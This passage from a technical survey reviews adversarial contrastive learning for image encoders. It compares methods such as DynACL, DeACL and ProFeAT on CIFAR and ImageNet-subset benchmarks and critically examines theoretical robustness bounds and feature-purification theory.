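Xu and colleagues also found that DynACL does worse than ACL after SLF on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other common corruptions. They suspect that weak late augmentation makes the encoder overfit to clean CIFAR-10 images. Their CIFAR-10 results give this little support, because DynACL is 2.9 points behind on clean images, 2.7 behind under the mildest corruptions and only 0.3 behind under the most severe. Most of the deficit therefore reflects its lower clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results are slightly better evidence, because the two encoders are level on clean images and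 DynACL is 1.2 points behind under the most severe corruptions.

### Larger networks and larger images

*ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) ran DynACL++ on WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many weights as ResNet-18. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.50%, a point lower than the original ResNet-18 result. The same change of network raised the robust accuracy of supervised TRADES training from 47.60% to 51.59%. The augmentation schedule therefore did not help DynACL++ benefit from a bigger network, though its settings may have needed adjusting.

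Evidence from larger images is scarce, partly because adversarial contrastive training takes so much compute. Xu and colleagues pretrained DynACL on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, at 256 × 256 pixels. A ResNet-18 reached 79.41% clean and 57.15% robust accuracy, and a ResNet-50 reached 80.74% and 58.98%. The method works at this size, but they didn't train ACL with fixed augmentation or a supervised network for comparison, so the results don't show whether the schedule helps.

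Small crops may do less harm in large photographs, where a tenth of the image can still contain a recognisable object. But large photographs also contain more empty sky and blank wall. Nobody has yet measured the distribution gap or the class distances for such images.

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) trained an adversarial SimCLR on fixed-size patches cropped from CIFAR images. Larger patches gave more robustness but lower clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues found the same trade-off with their strength setting.

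They also tried using more crops instead of milder ones. Their version of EMP-SSL, a method without negatives, takes 16 random crops of each image, attacks each one separately, and pulls their features towards the average. After ALF on CIFAR-10, it reached 76.55% clean accuracy and 28.49% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 72.86% and 16.81% for adversarial SimCLR with two crops. On ImageNet100, they tested faster versions of both methods, which update the perturbation and the weights from the same gradient computation. Accuracy under PGD was 13.94% with 16 crops and 6.06% with two.

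These comparisons are weak evidence for using many crops. EMP-SSL also uses a different loss from SimCLR, and the SimCLR baseline is poor, since ACL exceeds 40% on CIFAR-10 after ALF even under AutoAttack. Ghofrani and Jamshidi's AutoAttack results also contain an apparent error. Their EMP-SSL encoder scores 23.93% at 4/255 but 26.57% at 8/255, and accuracy should not rise with the budget because the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does.

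### Strong augmentation that helps

Some strong augmentations raise robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues trained supervised networks with AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of colour changes and distortions, and robust accuracy rose, though only slightly with early stopping.

Addepalli and colleagues found a similar benefit without labels. In their method, ProFeAT, a student network learns to match the features of a teacher, an ordinary SimCLR encoder, on clean images while keeping its own features stable under attack. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with GAMA, an attack that estimates AutoAttack results with less computation. With mild augmentation for both networks, the student had 56.57% clean and 25.29% robust accuracy. Giving the student AutoAugment images raised these to 61.05% and 27.41%. Robust accuracy was highest, at 28.15%, when both networks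 received separately drawn AutoAugment images.

These results don't necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues. AutoAugment keeps most of the photograph in view, so it should rarely produce the blank or unrecognisable images that very small crops do. ProFeAT's student doesn't need overlapping views to learn which images belong together, because the teacher's features already group them. Training ACL with AutoAugment, or ProFeAT with crops as small as a tenth of the image, would help show which difference matters.

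## Separating feature learning from adversarial training

RoCL, ACL and DynACL each use a single training run both to learn features that group images and to keep those features stable under attack. DynACL weakens its augmentation over time because the two goals seem to need different settings. A more radical solution is to train a separate network for each goal and leave the contrastive loss out of the adversarial stage.

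### DeACL's two stages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, call this approach DeACL. The first stage trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder $f_1$, the teacher, for 1,000 epochs without attacks. The second stage freezes the teacher and trains another encoder $f_2$, the student, for 100 epochs to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x), f_1(x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta), f_2(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = 2.$$

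The first term uses the teacher's feature vector as a label, which the student learns to reproduce on clean images. The second keeps the student's features stable under attack. Five steps of PGD look for the perturbation that moves the student's features furthest from the teacher's vector:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta), f_1(x)\big).$$

DeACL needs no negatives, because the teacher's vectors already differ between images and a collapsed student could not match them.

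The loss does not compare attacked features directly with the teacher's vector. Zhang and colleagues tried direct matching and found it worse, as did Addepalli and colleagues in ProFeAT, which builds on DeACL. On CIFAR-100, direct matching raised clean accuracy from 61.05% to 65.34% but lowered robust accuracy from 27.41% to 22.40%. One possible reason is that two vectors can both be fairly close to a target and still be far from each other.

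Separating the stages also saves a lot of computation. Suppose contrastive learning needs ten times as many epochs as supervised training, and attacks make each epoch take seven times as long. Joint training then takes 70 times as much computation as supervised training, while separate stages take about 17 times as much. The table compares the methods on a ResNet-18 after SLF and gives the number of forward or backward passes per training image, including those for the teacher.

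| Method | Passes | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 6,000 | 3.18 | 79.90% | 23.38% | 8.66% |
| ACL | 12,000 | 2.65 | 77.88% | 39.13% | 16.33% |
| AdvCL | 13,000 | 12.60 | 80.85% | 42.57% | 19.78% |
| DeACL | 1,700 | 0.45 | 80.17% | 45.31% | 20.34% |

DeACL is the most robust of the four and takes about a sixth of ACL's training time. Its lead over ACL on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.1 after AFF.

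### What the second stage needs

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the second stage at a time, again on CIFAR-10 with SLF.

| Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DeACL | 80.17% | 45.31% |
| Student starts from random weights | 79.47% | 44.63% |
| With a contrastive loss added | 72.19% | 34.18% |
| With weight decay of $10^{-6}$ instead of $5\times10^{-4}$ | 81.88% | 34.77% |
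| With strong augmentation of clean images only | 74.85% | 34.47% |
| With strong augmentation of attacked images only | 79.93% | 7.62% |

DeACL normally starts the student from the teacher's weights, but starting from random weights works almost as well. The student must therefore get most of the benefit of self-supervised learning from the target vectors.

Adding a contrastive loss to the adversarial stage lowers robust accuracy by 11 points. This is evidence against using one there, but the loss might have done better with different settings, because the other settings suited a stage without it.

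Part of DeACL's lead may come from its weight decay setting. RoCL and ACL both used $10^{-6}$, and at that value DeACL does worse than ACL. At AdvCL's value of $10^{-4}$, DeACL reaches 43.26%, less than a percentage point above AdvCL. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a similar search might improve the joint methods too, but each trial would take far more computation. DeACL's saving in computation is therefore better established than its gain in robustness.

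### Why plain matching falls short

DeACL gains little from a larger network. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-34-10, DeACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.15% to 48.85%, while supervised TRADES training gained four points.

They blame a mismatch between what the teacher learned and what the student needs. Because SimCLR's task is to tell images apart, class information may be weak in the teacher's last layer. A student that copies this layer gives most weight to the layer's strongest features and may lose the weak ones.

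To test this, they first trained students on CIFAR-100 without any attacks. A SimCLR teacher with 70.85% accuracy produced a student with 64.90%, while a supervised teacher with 69.96% produced one with 71.73%. Copying therefore worked well when the teacher's features already suited classification.

To fix this, they give the student a projection head during training, as SimCLR does. Only the head's output has to match the teacher, so the encoder can keep information that the teacher's last layer de-emphasizes. In the test without attacks, a head raised the student's accuracy to 73.14%, above its teacher's. The similarity between the student's and teacher's features fell from 0.94 to 0.19, but the head's output still matched the teacher closely, with a similarity of 0.92.

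ProFeAT reuses the head from the teacher's SimCLR training, freezes it, and applies it to both networks. For a function $g$, let

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(f_1(x)), g(f_2(x))\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(f_2(x)), g(f_2(x+\delta))\big), \qquad \beta = 8.$$

ProFeAT computes this loss once with the head as $g$ and once on the features themselves, and averages the two. The attack lowers both the student's similarity to the teacher after the head and the similarity between the student's clean and attacked features.

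A seemingly simpler version, which matches the teacher only after the head and requires stability only in the features, failed on CIFAR-100. With $\beta = 1$ it had 67.34% clean but 0.46% robust accuracy, and with $\beta = 100$ the encoder collapsed. This is probably because the features can share one large component, which makes any two of them look similar, while the head can still predict the class from the small remainder, which an attack can change.

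These are the results for WideResNet-34-10 after SLF, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised TRADES | 85.50% | 51.59% | 59.87% | 25.72% |
| DynACL++ | 80.97% | 45.50% | 52.60% | 20.58% |
| DeACL | 83.83% | 48.85% | 52.92% | 23.82% |
| ProFeAT | 87.62% | 51.95% | 61.08% | 26.81% |

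ProFeAT's robust accuracy is about three points higher than DeACL's on both datasets. If robustness were measured with PGD instead, DeACL would rank above ProFeAT on CIFAR-10, with 57.09% against 54.50%. With the smaller ResNet-18, ProFeAT is about a point less robust than DeACL on CIFAR-10.

The head mainly improves clean accuracy. Adding it alone to DeACL raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.4. AutoAugment for the student raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and left clean accuracy unchanged.

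Zhang and colleagues had found that adding a head to DeACL lowered its robust accuracy to 42.48%. How the head is used may explain the disagreement. In ProFeAT's experiments, a frozen head on the student alone cut clean accuracy to 40.43%, and a shared head that kept training was no better than having no head.

### Treating the second stage as supervised training

If the teacher's vectors act as labels, techniques from supervised adversarial training should work in the second stage. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) tested two of them in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*. They first showed that DeACL also generalises poorly. With a ResNet-34, accuracy under PGD was 75.59% on CIFAR-10 training images and 56.55% on test images. The gap on CIFAR-100 was 22 points.

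ProFeAT first adds more varied images. The student trains on mildly and strongly altered images, both clean and attacked, with separate normalisation layers for each of the four combinations. The teacher supplies a target for each altered image. ProFeAT creates the strong versions with TrivialAugment, which picks an alteration and its strength at random. It avoids AutoAugment because that method's designers chose its alterations by measuring accuracy on labelled images, though by that standard ProFeAT is not completely label-free either.

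The second addition is weight perturbation. After 60 epochs, each step shifts the student's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the student to do well despite the shift. This favours solutions that don't depend on exact weights.

| Network and dataset | Clean, DeACL → new method | AutoAttack, DeACL → new method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.17% → 81.76% | 45.31% → 45.12% |
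| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 82.46% → 84.57% | 47.99% → 49.22% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 83.32% → 85.22% | 48.24% → 49.49% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 51.44% → 53.54% | 21.31% → 23.42% |

The larger networks gain one or two points of robust accuracy. The ResNet-18 gains none, and Zhang, Tang and Cao think it is too small to learn from the extra variety. Under PGD attack on CIFAR-100, the images alone added 1.4 points and the weight perturbation alone added 1.7. The gap between accuracy on training and test images narrowed but remained about 17 points on both datasets.

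Their results and ProFeAT's seem to contradict DeACL's finding that strong augmentation hurts the second stage, but DeACL's strong augmentation used the small random crops common in contrastive learning.

### How far the inference holds

These experiments support a narrow conclusion. If a student trained only to match fixed targets and stay stable under adversarial perturbation is at least as robust as a jointly trained encoder, the adversarial stage doesn't need a self-supervised loss. Self-supervision would provide useful targets, and the student would learn stability in the adversarial stage. It can't get that stability from the teacher, because ordinary SimCLR encoders have almost no robust accuracy.

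The case for separation would be weaker if joint training gave better results with the same compute. No such direct comparison is available, but existing results favour separation. The coreset version of ACL reached 37.21% robust accuracy in 30% of ACL's usual time, while DeACL takes about a sixth of that time and reaches 45.31%. DynACL++ and ASTrA do slightly better, at 46.46% and 46.40%, but DynACL++ needs seven times as many passes as DeACL. Addepalli and colleagues got 48.15% when they reran DeACL with their own teacher.

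Liu and Huang (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, find a theoretical link between low adversarial contrastive loss and robustness in later tasks, which is a possible counterargument. But an encoder can have a low contrastive loss without being trained to minimize it. If DeACL's student copies targets that keep images apart and its features stay stable, its contrastive loss should be fairly low.

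The results should also depend little on the teacher's objective, provided the teacher's features are useful. The table gives the students' robust accuracy with different teachers. The results in the ProFeAT column use a trainable head and were measured with GAMA, the faster substitute for AutoAttack.

| Teacher's objective | DeACL, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ProFeAT, WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
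| SimCLR | 45.31% | 26.57% |
| MoCo (v2 for DeACL, v3 for ProFeAT) | 46.29% | 26.65% |
| BYOL | 44.14% | 26.82% |
| SimSiam | Not tested | 26.69% |
| VICReg | 43.65% | Not tested |
| DINO | Not tested | 24.80% |
| Barlow Twins | 41.31% | 24.48% |

The objective matters somewhat. Barlow Twins, which trains the entries of the feature vector to be uncorrelated, is the worst teacher in both columns. Teacher accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences, since the SimSiam and DINO teachers were almost equally accurate (68.60% and 68.75%) but their students differed by two points. In ProFeAT's results, BYOL and SimSiam, which train without negatives, do as well as SimCLR, which uses them. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that teachers trained with negatives make more robust students.

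Training the teacher longer also helps the student. When Addepalli and colleagues extended SimCLR training from 100 to 1,000 epochs, the teacher's accuracy rose from 55.73% to 70.85% and the student's robust accuracy rose from 20.86% to 27.41%. Better targets therefore improve robustness as well as clean accuracy, so the stages do not fully separate feature learning from robustness.

A robust teacher can help too. With plain matching, replacing the SimCLR teacher with a TRADES one raised the student's robust accuracy from 24.63% to 27.17%, even though the TRADES teacher was 11 points less accurate on clean images. But TRADES uses labels, so the gain may come from class information in the targets rather than from their stability.

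The most serious contrary evidence comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, whose DeACL version of an ImageNet DINO encoder kept only 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a task attack. They attribute this to the change of dataset, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because a DeACL ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 kept 30.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on STL-10 in Addepalli and colleagues' tests, though those two datasets have similar classes. Kowalczuk and colleagues also used no weight decay, and DeACL's original results suggest that this could greatly reduce robustness. With longer training, resistance to feature attacks levelled off after about ten epochs, and resistance to most task attacks hardly changed.

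### Making an existing encoder robust

If the second stage needs only a teacher's outputs, the teacher can be any published encoder. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that finetuning DINO and DINOv2 with FARE, a feature-matching method developed for CLIP, brought their image similarity scores closer to human judgments. *LORE* (2025) reports that such finetuning is often unstable at the start and lowers clean accuracy, and adds a constraint that keeps the new features close to the originals.

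Other methods do not change the encoder's weights. *Robustness Tokens* adds a few trained vectors to DINOv2's input and reports much better accuracy under attack in classification and segmentation. Liu and Huang put a robust autoencoder in front of the encoder to clean each image. They train the autoencoder without access to the encoder.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) keeps feature learning and adversarial robustness in separate networks even after training. Its system, ZePAD, combines two adversarially finetuned public encoders with a third encoder trained only on clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the classifiers' predictions are combined with weights proportional to $m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$, where $m$ is the probability a classifier gives its top class. ZePAD needs class labels for the adversarial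 finetuning.

On a dataset of animal photographs, ZePAD raised a DINO encoder's clean accuracy from 85.01% to 91.66% and its accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 74.71%. But the attack, AdvEncoder, uses a public encoder to create perturbations, without using the gradients of the complete system. Combining ZePAD's three encoders without adversarial finetuning gave 59.40% under attack, so much of the protection comes from the attack's failure to transfer between encoders.

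PGD on the whole system would be a harder test, because it could target the undefended third encoder. If the attack made that encoder's classifier assign a probability of 1 to a wrong class while the other two classifiers each had a top probability of 0.5, the wrong class would get 82% of the total weight.

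## What has been proved about adversarial contrastive learning

Experiments show that a classifier built on an adversarially pretrained encoder can resist attacks even though the pretraining loss doesn't involve classes, but they don't explain why. Theorists have approached this question in two ways. Generalisation bounds use the pretraining loss to set an upper bound on the classifier's loss under attack. Feature-purification theory identifies which part of a network's weights an attack exploits. An upper bound is informative only if it is lower than the loss of an encoder that has learned nothing, and one can use the formulas to estimate whether it is, even where a paper gives no value.

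### Why a contrastive loss finds classes at all

Early theory of contrastive learning without attacks assumed that the two images in a positive pair are independent examples of the same class, so a photo of one cat could be paired with a photo of any other cat. In practice, both are views of the same photo. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. They treat every possible view as a point in a graph and connect views that come from the same image. If the views overlap enough, these connections link the images of a class into a cluster. Minimising their version of the contrastive loss amounts to a spectral decomposition of this graph, a standard way to find clusters, and they prove that a linear classifier on the resulting features is accurate.

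*Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) gives a similar guarantee based on the overlap between views of same-class images. It also proposes a score that needs no labels and reports that this score tracks accuracy on later tasks.

These guarantees average over random views, which almost never include an adversarial image, so they don't extend to robustness.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, need no assumptions about the augmentations. They compare a contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$ with a supervised version $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}$ that leaves out the false negatives. For $C$ classes of equal size, they prove that

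$$0 \le \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}} \le \log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right).$$

The proof bounds how much the false negatives can add to the denominator of the loss. At a temperature of 1, the gap is at most 0.007 with 1,000 classes and 0.60 with ten. At the more common temperature of 0.5, the same argument gives $e^4$ in place of $e^2$, and the limit for ten classes rises to 1.96. Training at this temperature can lower the loss by only about 2 from that of a collapsed encoder, so the bound is nearly uninformative for CIFAR-10 but informative for ImageNet. In the experiments, the gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of classes.

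Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, bound how far the features from these two losses can drift apart during training. They describe the bound as negligible in practice, but it grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. With 10,000 training steps of size 0.1, batches of 256, a temperature of 0.5 and 1,000 classes, the bound allows the two matrices of pairwise similarities for 50,000 images to differ by about 8 million, although they can never differ by more than 100,000. Their experiments are better evidence that the features stay similar. In one comparison, the weights of the two networks moved in directions 86° apart, while the features of a class moved in directions only 28° apart.

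### From contrastive loss to robust classification

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, add an attack to the early theory. Let $x'$ be an attacked image, $x^+$ its positive and $x^-$ a negative. With a single negative, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big),$$

where $\ell$ can be the hinge loss, $\ell(v)=\max(0,1-v)$. Let $\tilde{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$ be the average of this loss under the worst allowed attack. Let $\tilde{L}_{\mathrm{class}}$ be the loss under attack of the best linear classifier, averaged over random two-class tasks. If $q$ is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, then with high probability

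$$\tilde{L}_{\mathrm{class}} \le \frac{1}{1-q}\left(\tilde{L}_{\mathrm{con}} - q\,\ell(0) + G\right),$$

where $G$ allows for the limited number of training examples.

The main step of the proof is that, because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss over many positives and negatives for a fixed attacked image is at least the loss for the average positive and the average negative. The average positive is the mean feature vector of the image's own class, and the average negative is the mean of another class. A classifier that uses these means as its weights has the margin $f(x')\cdot(\mu_{\text{own}}-\mu_{\text{other}})$. Any attack that fools the classifier therefore also raises the contrastive loss. If the negative comes from the same class, the means cancel and the loss is $\ell(0)$, which the formula subtracts.

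The result would be useful if $G$ were zero. With ten equally common classes and an adversarial contrastive loss of 0.4, the classifier's hinge loss would then be at most $(0.4-0.1)/0.9=0.33$. Each wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an attack could succeed on at most a third of images.

But the proof assumes that positives are independent images of one class, an assumption HaoChen and colleagues had removed for clean training. If both views come from one photograph, the average positive is the mean of that photograph's views, not of its class. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training against an instance-wise attack like RoCL's protects class boundaries.

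The sample term $G$ is also far too large. For a fully connected network with $D$ layers and $P$ weights, trained on $N$ triples of an image, a positive and a negative, its main part is of the order

$$K\sqrt{\frac{D\,P}{N}}.$$

The factor $K$ grows with the square of the product of the layers' weight norms and with the perturbation budget. Zou and Liu derive this from the network's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels.

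Shrinking the weights cannot make the bound useful, because $K/2$ is also an upper limit on the product inside the contrastive loss. The hinge loss reaches zero only if that product reaches 1, so zero loss requires $K$ to be at least 2. At $K = 2$, with 18 layers, 11 million weights (about the size of ResNet-18) and 50,000 triples, $G$ is about 126, taking the unstated constant as 1. Even a collapsed encoder has a loss of only 1, and reducing $G$ to that level would take about 800 million independent triples.

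The formula still suggests that penalising large weight norms should help. Zou and Liu tested this on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network, with erratic results. At a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 46.71% to about 48.2%, but a penalty 100 times as strong gave the same gain. Under the fast gradient sign method, two of the three penalty strengths had no effect and the third added almost ten points. Zou and Liu also averaged several positives and several negatives in each comparison, which tightens the bound because the averages are closer to the class means. Larger groups did give higher robust accuracy.

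### A bound based on the clean loss

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, start from the clean loss instead. Let $F_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $F_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the distributions of the encoder's features for clean and attacked images. Their basic inequality is

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} \le \min_W \sqrt{L_{\mathrm{clean}}(W)}\left(1+\sqrt{D(F_{\mathrm{adv}},F_{\mathrm{clean}})}\right),$$

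where $W$ is a linear classifier, $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is its ordinary classification loss, and $D$ measures the difference between the distributions. $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ averages the square root of the loss under attack. They then bound $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ using InfoNCE, again with independent positives from one class. They conclude that lowering the clean contrastive loss should improve robustness, and so should making the attacked features resemble the clean ones as a group.

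The inequality can't hold in general, because $D$ doesn't depend on which image each feature vector came from. Suppose half the images are cats and half are dogs, and an attack swaps the cats' features with the dogs'. The overall distribution of features stays the same, so $D=0$ and the right-hand side can be close to zero, yet the classifier gets every attacked image wrong. The result needs a further condition that ties features to their labels under attack, which comes close to assuming robustness.

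The sample term has the same problem as Zou and Liu's. It contains the number of weights divided by $2\sqrt{N}$, multiplied by a logarithm that is normally greater than 1. For a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 examples, the first factor is about 25,000, while InfoNCE cannot exceed about 10 with 510 negatives and a temperature of 0.5.

The experiments give the conclusions some support. Tran and colleagues found that putting more weight on the clean contrastive loss raised both clean and robust accuracy, but DynACL gained robustness by lowering that weight late in training. Tran and colleagues also added a term that makes attacked and clean features harder to tell apart, and a step that favours solutions less sensitive to small weight changes. Together these raised robust accuracy under PGD from 40.91% to 41.69% after SLF. Adding their method to ACL raised its AutoAttack result from 34.40% to 35.58%,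 still below the 37% to 39% that other teams measured for plain ACL.

### The distribution-shift bound

The bound in Luo and colleagues' appendix concerns the gap between augmented training images and unaltered test images. Let $c(x,x_0)$ be the cost of changing image $x_0$ into $x$, for example the distance between them. Let $\rho$ be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. For any $\gamma\ge 0$, the test loss satisfies

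$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{test}}[\ell] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aug}}\Big[\sup_x\{\ell(x)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\}\Big] + \text{sampling error}.$$

The supremum represents a softer attack, which may change a training image by any amount but incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ for each unit of change. The proof uses a known duality result, which states that the worst loss over all distributions within $\rho$ equals the smallest value of the first two terms over all $\gamma$. The proof then uses a standard argument to replace the full augmented distribution with a finite sample.

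Luo and colleagues never computed the bound, and they measured the gap with a different distance, but the bound's form still shows when it can be informative. Suppose the loss can't exceed $B$, and an augmented image is on average a distance $r$ from the nearest image with loss $B$. The supremum is then at least $B-\gamma r$ on average, so the right-hand side is at least $B+\gamma(\rho-r)$. If $\rho$ is larger than $r$, the right-hand side is therefore at least $B$, and the bound doesn't rule out any possible test loss.

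For an encoder trained to withstand changes of 8/255, $r$ may not be much larger than 8/255. Small crops and strong colour shifts change many pixels by far more than this, so the bound is almost certainly uninformative for the full contrastive recipe.

Experiments agree with the predicted direction. Weaker augmentation late in training made DynACL more robust, and Luo and colleagues found that strong augmentation also harms supervised adversarial training, which doesn't need overlapping views to find classes. However, the theorem is not specific to contrastive learning and does not explain why some strong augmentation helps.

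### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) traces how a two-layer network's weights change during training, whereas generalisation bounds treat the encoder mostly as a black box. The analysis uses labels and a simplified model of images, in which each image is a sum of orthogonal patterns $u_1,\dots,u_d$ plus noise. Only about $k$ of the patterns, far fewer than $d$, appear in any one image. The label is the sign of $\sum_j a_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is the amount of pattern $j$ in the image and the weights $a_j$ are all of similar size.

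After ordinary training, many of the network's neurons have weights of roughly the form

$$u_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j} a_{j'}u_{j'},$$

leaving out constants. The first term is a pure feature, which detects one pattern. The sum is what they call a dense mixture, a very small amount of every other pattern.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $k=25$, so each pattern in the mixture has a weight of about 0.0025. A clean image of length 1 contains 25 patterns of size 0.2 with random signs. Their effects on the mixture mostly cancel, leaving a response of about 0.0025. A perturbation of length 0.1 can be spread evenly over all 10,000 patterns, with signs that match the mixture. It changes each pattern by only 0.001, but the changes add up to a response of 0.025, ten times that of the clean image. Many neurons contain a similar mixture, so the effects accumulate across the network.

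The mixture forms because each training step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns, weighted by $a_j$, is one such direction. Clean images barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it. Adversarial images do activate it, which raises the loss, so adversarial training removes it and leaves the rest of the weights almost unchanged.

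In this model, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training after that gives nearly perfect robust accuracy against any perturbation within a small $\ell_2$ bound. The harmful direction doesn't depend on the network's random starting weights, which would explain why one attack often works on several networks.

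The theorems hold as $d$ grows very large and give no error rate for a network of realistic size. They also imply that training on a one-step gradient attack protects against every attack of the same size. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD, so the theoretical model leaves out something important about real images or deeper networks.

The main claim, that ordinary training already finds most of the useful features, has better support. Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It reached 46.0% robust accuracy starting from clean-trained weights and 45.7% starting from random ones. These results fit the claim, though similar final accuracy doesn't prove it.

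Robust features do not guarantee a robust classifier. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the early layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 and retrained the later layers on clean images. Robust accuracy was 0%, probably because the retrained layers developed fragile mixtures of their own.

### Purification without labels

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends purification to contrastive learning. It uses a similar model of images and a two-layer network, but studies the best possible weights instead of the training process. The two views in a positive pair contain the same patterns and differ only in noise, so the setup does not include cropping or recolouring.

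Purification provably lowers the adversarial loss almost entirely through the negatives. The contrastive loss depends on the inner product of two feature vectors. If an attack adds a trace of a pattern that the original image lacks, the positive lacks that pattern too, so the change is multiplied by zero. A negative may contain the pattern, and then the product changes. In a simulation with 1,000 patterns, mixing more patterns into each neuron raised the adversarial loss for negative pairs but hardly affected it for positive pairs.

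This result is specific to their loss and doesn't mean that robustness requires negatives. DeACL's adversarial stage uses no negatives, and its student is more robust than ACL's encoder.

Xing and colleagues also prove that a final layer trained on clean images keeps the robustness if every neuron detects only one pattern and the new task uses the same basic patterns. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's work, the result gives only rates of growth. Their test on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-18, RoCL's code for the contrastive version, and PGD at 8/255.

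| Pretraining | Images used to train the final layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Supervised adversarial | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Supervised adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Contrastive adversarial | Clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Contrastive adversarial | Adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

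A clean-trained final layer inherits most of the robustness, as the theorem predicts. An adversarially trained final layer adds another seven points after contrastive pretraining, so the real features are probably not fully purified. The 39.3% is also likely too high, because RoCL's accuracy drops sharply under AutoAttack.

Wen and Li had earlier shown in theory that random masking can also purify features in contrastive learning, but Xing and colleagues found that this augmentation alone did little for robustness in practice. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related kind of stability in masked autoencoders. Across 100 random maskings of the same image, the features kept nearly the same direction, and in one example their length stayed between 92.4 and 95.4. This stability doesn't imply adversarial robustness, because the masks were random rather than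 chosen to attack the model.

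## Whether training without labels matches supervised adversarial training

The known generalisation bounds are too loose to settle whether label-free training works as well as supervised adversarial training, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Several teams have reported a match or even a win for label-free training. A comparison is fair only if it meets four conditions:

- Equal data: both methods train on the same images. Otherwise the result may only show that extra images help.
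- An equally tuned baseline: a well-chosen version of supervised adversarial training can be several points better than a plain one.
- The same finetuning protocol: AFF is itself supervised adversarial training, so an AFF result can't show what an encoder learned without labels.
- A strong attack: PGD overstated RoCL's robust accuracy by almost 16 points in one experiment.

PGD can also overstate the robustness of supervised baselines. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) reports that one supervised method, Customized AT, does well under 20-step PGD but much worse under AutoAttack. The finetuning protocol affects how self-supervised and supervised encoders compare, even when they had no adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* finds that self-supervised encoders trained this way are generally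 more robust than a supervised one in linear evaluation, but that the comparison changes with full finetuning.

### Pseudo-labels as the baseline when labels are scarce

Supervised adversarial training can also use unlabelled images. In pseudo-labelling, an ordinary classifier learns from the few labelled images and labels the rest. Adversarial training then uses all the images.

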